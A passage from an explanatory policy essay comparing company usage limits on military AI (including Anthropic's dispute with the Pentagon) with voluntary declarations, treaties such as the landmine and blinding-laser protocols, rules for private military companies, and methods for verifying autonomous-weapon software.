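The democratic argument would be stronger if elected lawmakers had set detailed limits. Congress has required reports on autonomous weapons but has not banned them, so "any lawful use" leaves many decisions to Pentagon policy. Officials appointed by the president write that policy, which gives it a democratic basis that a company's terms lack. But they can change it quickly without a vote in Congress and apply it in secret.

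Anthropic's position also has a weakness. A company that writes its own limits can make them self-serving instead of humane, or remove them when a large contract comes up, and the public has no vote on either. Google's pledge, for example, lasted less than seven years.

### What a contract can and cannot do

A supplier can sue over a broken usage limit even without a treaty, but people outside the contract normally cannot. The Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded could not use Microsoft's terms to demand deletion of the recordings. Anthropic's limits applied to the Pentagon less directly, because it obtained Claude largely through other companies that had agreed to those limits.

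| Question | Google's 2018 pledge | Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance | Anthropic's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Google | Its customers, including armies | The Pentagon, largely through partner companies |
| What is required? | Not building weapons or abusive surveillance tools | No mass surveillance of civilians | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans |
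| Who checks? | Google | Microsoft, without reading customers' files | The Pentagon, since Anthropic cannot see how it uses Claude |
| What does a breach cost? | Protests and bad publicity | Loss of services | Possibly a claim for breach of contract, if Anthropic finds out |
| How easily can someone withdraw the rule? | Google did it by editing a web page | Microsoft can change its terms | The company can drop them, or the customer can go elsewhere |

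The size of the customer helps explain the different outcomes for Microsoft and Anthropic. Microsoft has yearly sales of more than $280 billion, so it could risk angering one Israeli unit, which could replace Microsoft but do little to punish it. The US government could both replace and punish Anthropic. Losing the Pentagon agreement would cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of restrictions, including the ban on dealing with military contractors, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least ten times the agreement's maximum value.

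Lin's ruling removed the threat to most of that revenue, but only after Anthropic sued the US government. A start-up with one military customer might run out of money before a judge heard its case. Other suppliers have seen the risk of refusing, and some will probably accept "any lawful use" without arguing.

A supplier keeps some bargaining power if its product is hard to replace. In April 2026, while the government was still defending the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities. According to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

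## The argument over whether voluntary rules can replace a treaty

Company terms of use are one of several voluntary rules that now apply to military AI. The table compares these rules and includes a binding one, the 1996 landmine protocol, in the last row.

| Rule | Who is covered? | What is required? | Who checks? | What does a breach cost? | How easily can someone withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
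| GRID | Investors who choose to use it | Checks on how customers use weapons | Nobody | Some embarrassment at most | At any time, unannounced |
| Church of England and Norwegian fund rules | Companies the funds might own | Staying within limits on products, revenue or conduct | The fund and, in Norway, an ethics council | The loss of one shareholder | The fund or government can rewrite them |
| NATO Innovation Fund's framework | Start-ups that want its money | Answers on testing, governance and safeguards | The fund | Perhaps no investment | The fund can change it |
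| Directive 3000.09 | The US Defense Department | Human judgement, realistic tests, senior review of some weapons | The department, which reports to Congress | Refusal to approve the weapon | The department can rewrite it |
| Proposed testing consortium | States that join | Shared testing standards | Mostly each government | Not specified | Probably at any time |
| Political Declaration | 54 states at the last confirmed count | Ten broad measures | Each state | Criticism | At any time |
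| REAIM's Pathways to Action | 45 states | Testing rules in procurement, incident reports | Each state | Criticism | At any time |
| UNIDIR's framework | Companies that choose to follow it | Not yet settled | Nobody so far | Nothing so far | At any time |
| Microsoft's and Anthropic's terms | Their customers | No mass surveillance and, for Anthropic, no lethal autonomous warfare | The supplier or the customer, with large blind spots | Loss of service or a contract claim | The supplier can edit them and the customer can leave |
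| Amended Protocol II on mines (binding) | 107 states | Numerical limits on mines that stay live | States report to one another | Talks between states, and prosecution at home for some offences | With a year's notice, and not in the middle of a war |

The voluntary rules differ most in the penalty for breaking them, and none combines a serious penalty with wide membership. Microsoft could switch off a service and the Pentagon can refuse to approve a weapon, because each controls something that others need. But Microsoft's terms cover only its own customers, and the Pentagon's directive covers only US forces. The two declarations cover dozens of states, but a government that ignores them risks only criticism.

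### Why some governments prefer voluntary rules

Most governments that resist a treaty still accept that autonomous weapons need some limits. In December 2021 an American official, Josh Dorosin, told experts meeting in Geneva that a non-binding code of conduct was the best way forward. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes two proposals from March 2022. A group of six states led by the United States offered "principles and best practices", and Britain suggested a manual on how international humanitarian law applies to these weapons.

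At the July 2022 talks, Russia, India and the United States argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. A missile that recognises an ambulance and turns away is better than one that doesn't, and a broad ban might prohibit both. These governments think armies mainly need advice on applying IHL, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Russia also argued that machines cannot panic, and Cuba replied that panic may be a useful human trait. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that at the 2026 review conference Russia cited its own earlier paper, which said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

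The argument that voluntary rules can replace a treaty has four premises: a treaty is worth little without the main military powers, those powers will not join one, voluntary rules are faster to write and easier to revise, and other states will come to expect compliance if enough states follow the rules for long enough.

### A treaty without the main powers

The United States never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but for many years its conduct moved towards the ban. It has not used such mines since 1991, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002, and it stopped making them in 1997. President Obama limited their possible use to the Korean peninsula in 2014. Trump lifted that limit in 2020. Biden restored it in 2022 but agreed in 2024 to supply mines to Ukraine. The ban probably influenced American policy, although American forces also had little need for mines in the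 wars they fought after 1991.

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Human Rights Clinic made a similar claim about cluster munitions in December 2021. They credited the 2008 convention with influencing the United States, which had not joined it but had carried out only one cluster munition strike since its adoption. Nineteen months later the United States began sending the weapons to Ukraine. In both cases a treaty seems to have restrained a country outside it while that country could do without the weapon. Many armies now think they need autonomy because jammers cut the radio links to their drones. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore probably restrain countries outside it less.

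The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a worse precedent. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, and there is no evidence that any has given up a warhead because of it. Human Rights Watch notes that 124 states took part in the negotiations and argues that the nuclear powers' absence made ambitious terms possible.

A treaty could still change the market for the weapons. If 60 states banned drones that choose human targets, American, Israeli and Chinese companies would have to offer those states a different version or lose the sales. This would matter most to companies that depend on exports, as Textron did for its cluster bomb, and much less to companies that sell mainly to their own government.

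A treaty would bind its members more firmly than a declaration, because its duties are harder to abandon, but it would do little more to restrain powers that didn't join.

Those powers do sometimes accept a ban. In the early 1990s states disagreed about whether existing law prohibited lasers designed to blind people. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese state company was offering one for sale. In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) nevertheless agreed by consensus on a protocol banning blinding lasers. The United States cancelled its rifle laser that month and has since joined the protocol, as have Russia and China. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites the ban as proof that early regulation works. However, blinding lasers were a narrow category with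 few military uses, so armies lost little by giving them up.

So far, the premise that the main powers will refuse a treaty holds. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the treaty's supporters made concessions on the last night of the review conference. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, the draft promised only to "negotiate" an instrument of unspecified legal force, and by half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate". Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the final wording supports the account. The majority gave up the mandate it had sought in order to keep the main powers in the talks, and those powers have still not promised to accept anything.

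### Speed and revision

Voluntary texts can be quick to write. Nine months after the Political Declaration's launch, 46 states had endorsed it, while the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons will have lasted at least 14 years.

The consensus rule explains much of that difference. Human Rights Watch found that the processes that produced the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons took between 7 and 15 months from launch to adoption. Participants in all three had agreed on the goal beforehand and could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote. States can therefore agree on a binding text as quickly as on a declaration if those that don't want it stay away, as they can with a declaration.

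Treaties can also include a simple procedure for updating technical details. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichoks to its lists of controlled chemicals in November 2019. The change took effect the following June. A protocol on autonomous weapons could put its bans in the main text and its testing rules in an annex that members could revise in a similar way.

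Because voluntary rules are easy to revise, a new government can also loosen them. Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) suggests, on the basis of drone warfare, that policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may work better in practice than regulation. These documents do reach the people who plan strikes, whereas a ministry has to turn a treaty into orders. But the protection that American drone policy gave civilians in places such as Yemen changed with the president. In 2013 Obama required near certainty that a strike outside a war zone would not kill or injure civilians. Trump replaced that policy with looser rules in 2017, and in 2019 he ended the duty to publish a yearly count of the civilians killed in such strikes. Biden tightened the rules again in 2022.

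### Whether practice creates expectations

Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, defends the Political Declaration as a confidence-building measure, an arrangement through which rivals share information to reduce the risk of accidental war. Kahn argues that one measure achieves little, but several can reinforce one another until they become norms. Cold War examples of such measures include the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1975 Helsinki Final Act.

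The Helsinki text is the most useful of these examples because it was not a treaty. It called for 21 days' notice of military exercises in Europe involving more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 the same states agreed in Stockholm on another non-binding text, which lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and let them inspect one another's exercises on the ground. Four years later the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed a binding treaty that limited their tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe. But Mikhail Gorbachev's change of Soviet policy probably did more to make these later agreements possible than the habit of following voluntary rules.

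Foreign governments could also see whether 25,000 troops had gathered without notice, but they can't see whether an army tested its targeting software or trained officers to question it. States form expectations from conduct they can observe, and most of the measures in the Political Declaration take place inside defence ministries. Kahn wrote in January 2024 that the endorsing states had to keep up momentum and find a way to measure progress, but American work on the declaration stopped about a year later.

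Such expectations also differ from legal duties. Practice becomes customary law only if states believe they are legally bound, and a government that endorses a text labelled non-binding makes clear that it does not yet believe this.

### The case against relying on voluntary rules

Human Rights Watch accepted that the American and British proposals of 2022 might have made military practice more uniform, but objected that they "would legitimize the use and further development" of any autonomous weapon that met the guidelines. It argued that a treaty could set more specific and enforceable rules and could cover development and production, whereas international humanitarian law mainly governs how armies use weapons. Shortly before the 2026 conference, its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

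The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is more concerned with legal certainty. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* points out that states disagree about which limits on autonomous weapons follow from existing law. One army could therefore field a weapon that its ally considers illegal. The ICRC fears that without binding rules, new practices will weaken the protection victims of war now have.

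The ICRC would ban only autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot predict and those that target people, because a soldier who was a lawful target at launch may have surrendered or been wounded by the time the weapon arrives. Others would face limits on their targets, area, duration and number of attacks. If nobody could switch a weapon off in time, it would need a self-destruct or self-neutralising device with a back-up that leaves it inert, much as the 1996 protocol requires for scattered landmines. In August 2026 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target humans, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

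States that want a treaty make further arguments. Pakistan, quoted by the Harvard Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch, warned that when governments risk few of their own soldiers, this "will certainly lower the thresholds for going to war". Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states asked the experts to consider whether armies should use a weapon, as well as whether they can use it lawfully. Testing standards cannot settle whether they should, because the question would remain even if the weapon never missed.

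One of the five complaints critics usually make about voluntary rules is that they create no legal duty. This is correct, and it matters most when a government changes its mind. For example, other states had no legal grounds to object when the Pentagon dropped its 1% limit on unexploded submunitions.

The lack of verification is a weaker objection, because states decide separately whether to make a rule binding and whether to let anyone check compliance. Many treaties also lack verification. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which provides for no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The 1986 Stockholm Document was voluntary but allowed inspections.

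Victims rarely get a remedy under either voluntary rules or a treaty. A farmer mistakenly injured by a drone has no claim under the Pathways to Action, and a weapons treaty would normally give rights to other states, not to the farmer. The cluster munitions convention goes somewhat further and requires member states to help victims on their own territory.

Voluntary rules are easier to leave than treaties, but the difference is modest in peacetime. Lithuania needed six months to leave the cluster munitions convention, while a government can abandon a declaration the same day. The difference matters more during a war, when that convention and the landmine protocol keep their members bound.

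The last complaint is that declarations reduce the pressure for new law. If they had weakened support for a treaty, the number of states in favour should have fallen or stalled after 2023. Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 states in favour of new law in 2022, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in November 2026. The two counts may use different criteria, so the growth is uncertain, but there is no sign of a decline. Declarations may still help the treaty's opponents, who can cite them when asked what they would accept instead.

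### Soft law as a step towards a treaty

Voluntary rules and treaties do not have to compete. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal place international rules on a scale from soft to hard, based on whether a rule is legally binding, how precise it is, and whether states let someone else interpret and apply it. Fully hard law is strong on all three, so their "soft law" includes some treaties, whereas the term usually means rules without legal force. Even Article 36, the binding duty to review new weapons, is fairly soft on their scale.

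Abbott and Snidal explain the choice between hard and soft law by the advantages and drawbacks of each. Hard law makes promises more credible, which is most valuable when a state could gain a lot by cheating and others would struggle to notice, as in much of arms control. But it takes longer to negotiate and limits governments' freedom more, which they guard most closely in matters of national security. It is also risky when nobody knows how a technology will develop. Soft law is quicker to negotiate and less restrictive. It also lets states learn before they commit themselves and makes it easier for strong and weak states to compromise.

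In military AI, secrecy makes credible promises valuable, which favours hard law, while national security concerns and fast-changing technology favour soft law. A likely compromise would bind states on a few clear points and leave the rest to voluntary standards. Delegates in Geneva came close to this idea on the conference's last night, when one draft that Løvold quotes proposed an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

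In *What does global military AI governance need?*, Javadi and Onderco (2024) expect voluntary rules to prepare the way for a treaty. They think neither the REAIM summits nor the Political Declaration can establish global rules. But they think REAIM could build the broad agreement a later convention would need, because it includes companies and researchers as well as governments. They are less hopeful about the declaration, which they regard largely as an American tool for competing with China. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR also favoured gradual steps. The Carnegie Council quotes him as saying of the 2024 Seoul summit that going "too fast, too soon" would discourage many countries from taking part.

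### The example of private military companies

Governments have already tried to regulate private military companies by starting with voluntary rules. In September 2007 guards from the American company Blackwater, who were protecting US diplomats, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. A year later 17 states, including the United States, Britain and China, agreed on the non-binding Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the ICRC had initiated.

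The document has two parts. The first restates the duties that states already have under international law when private military companies work for them, operate on their territory or are based there. The second lists about 70 good practices, such as checking a company's record before hiring it and requiring its guards to be identifiable. The text states that it creates no new legal obligations. Nearly 60 states now support it.

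In November 2010, 58 private security companies signed an International Code of Conduct with rules on using force, detaining people, vetting staff and reporting incidents. More than 700 had signed by 2013, when governments, companies and campaigners set up an association in Geneva to certify and monitor members. Far fewer companies joined than had signed the code, because members had to pay fees and accept outside scrutiny.

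Buyers then made some of these promises enforceable through their contracts. The Pentagon paid to develop a management standard, PSC.1, that auditors could certify companies against, and wrote it into its contracts for armed guards. The State Department made membership of the association a condition of its main contract for protecting diplomats. Switzerland went further, and since 2015 its law has required Swiss companies that offer security services abroad to join the code.

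There is much less evidence that guards behaved better than that companies adopted new procedures. There is no reliable count comparing unlawful shootings by certified and uncertified companies. Shootings of Iraqi civilians by American contractors seem to have become rarer after 2007, but certification began only in 2012. By then the State Department had put its own agents and cameras in convoys, Iraq had ended foreign contractors' immunity from its courts, and the war had become less violent. The voluntary rules may have helped keep standards up afterwards, though nobody has shown by how much.

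The system also doesn't cover companies whose customers don't ask for certification. Russia did not take part in the Montreux Document, and its Wagner Group never needed a certificate to work for the government of Mali. The UN human rights office found that Malian troops and foreign fighters, whom several governments identified as Wagner's, killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura in March 2022.

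No treaty has followed either. The UN Human Rights Council has had a group working on international rules for these companies since 2010. In 2017 it asked a new group to draft a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof", nearly the same wording as the mandate the CCW's experts received six years later. The soft law on private guards became binding through purchase contracts and one country's legislation, without an international agreement.

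Military AI could follow the same route, since a ministry can write UNIDIR's guidelines or a testing standard into its contracts. But the two cases differ in whose conduct needs to change. The State Department wanted to stop guards from shooting civilians, and the guards worked for the companies that signed its contracts. The army that buys targeting software also decides whom to attack. A contract can require the supplier to test the software, but it does not stop the army from using it carelessly.

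Blackwater's guards were eventually punished under criminal law, when an American court convicted four of them in 2014. President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

### Checking software

Inspectors can check a ban on a type of missile by counting missiles. Suppose a treaty instead allows drones that wait for an operator's approval to attack and bans those that attack without it. An army has 5,000 drones, and 2% of them break the rule. If the two types have different hardware, inspectors who open 100 drones at random have about an 87% chance of finding at least one banned drone (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If only the software differs, the army can reduce that chance to zero by loading the permitted version onto every drone before the inspectors arrive, then change it back when they leave.

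Software is harder to verify than most hardware, but inspectors could check some limits on autonomous weapons by examining the hardware. The size of a drone's battery caps how long it can search for targets, whatever its software, and a drone without a radio receiver can't obey a command to stop. However, a receiver would not prove that the drone waits for an order before it attacks.

Another approach is to check records after an attack. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies keep tamper-proof evidence of human control over each use of force. The method relies on a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file into a short code. Changing a single character in the file produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the code. After an attack, the army would send an international body the code for its file of video, sensor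 data and operator commands, but keep the file secret. If another state later complained, inspectors could examine the file, recalculate its code and compare it with the one the army sent.

A match would show that nobody had edited the record since the army sent the code, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. Inspectors might never learn of an attack if the army had sent no code for it. The army would also have to open the file when someone complained, which a treaty could require but a non-binding declaration could not.
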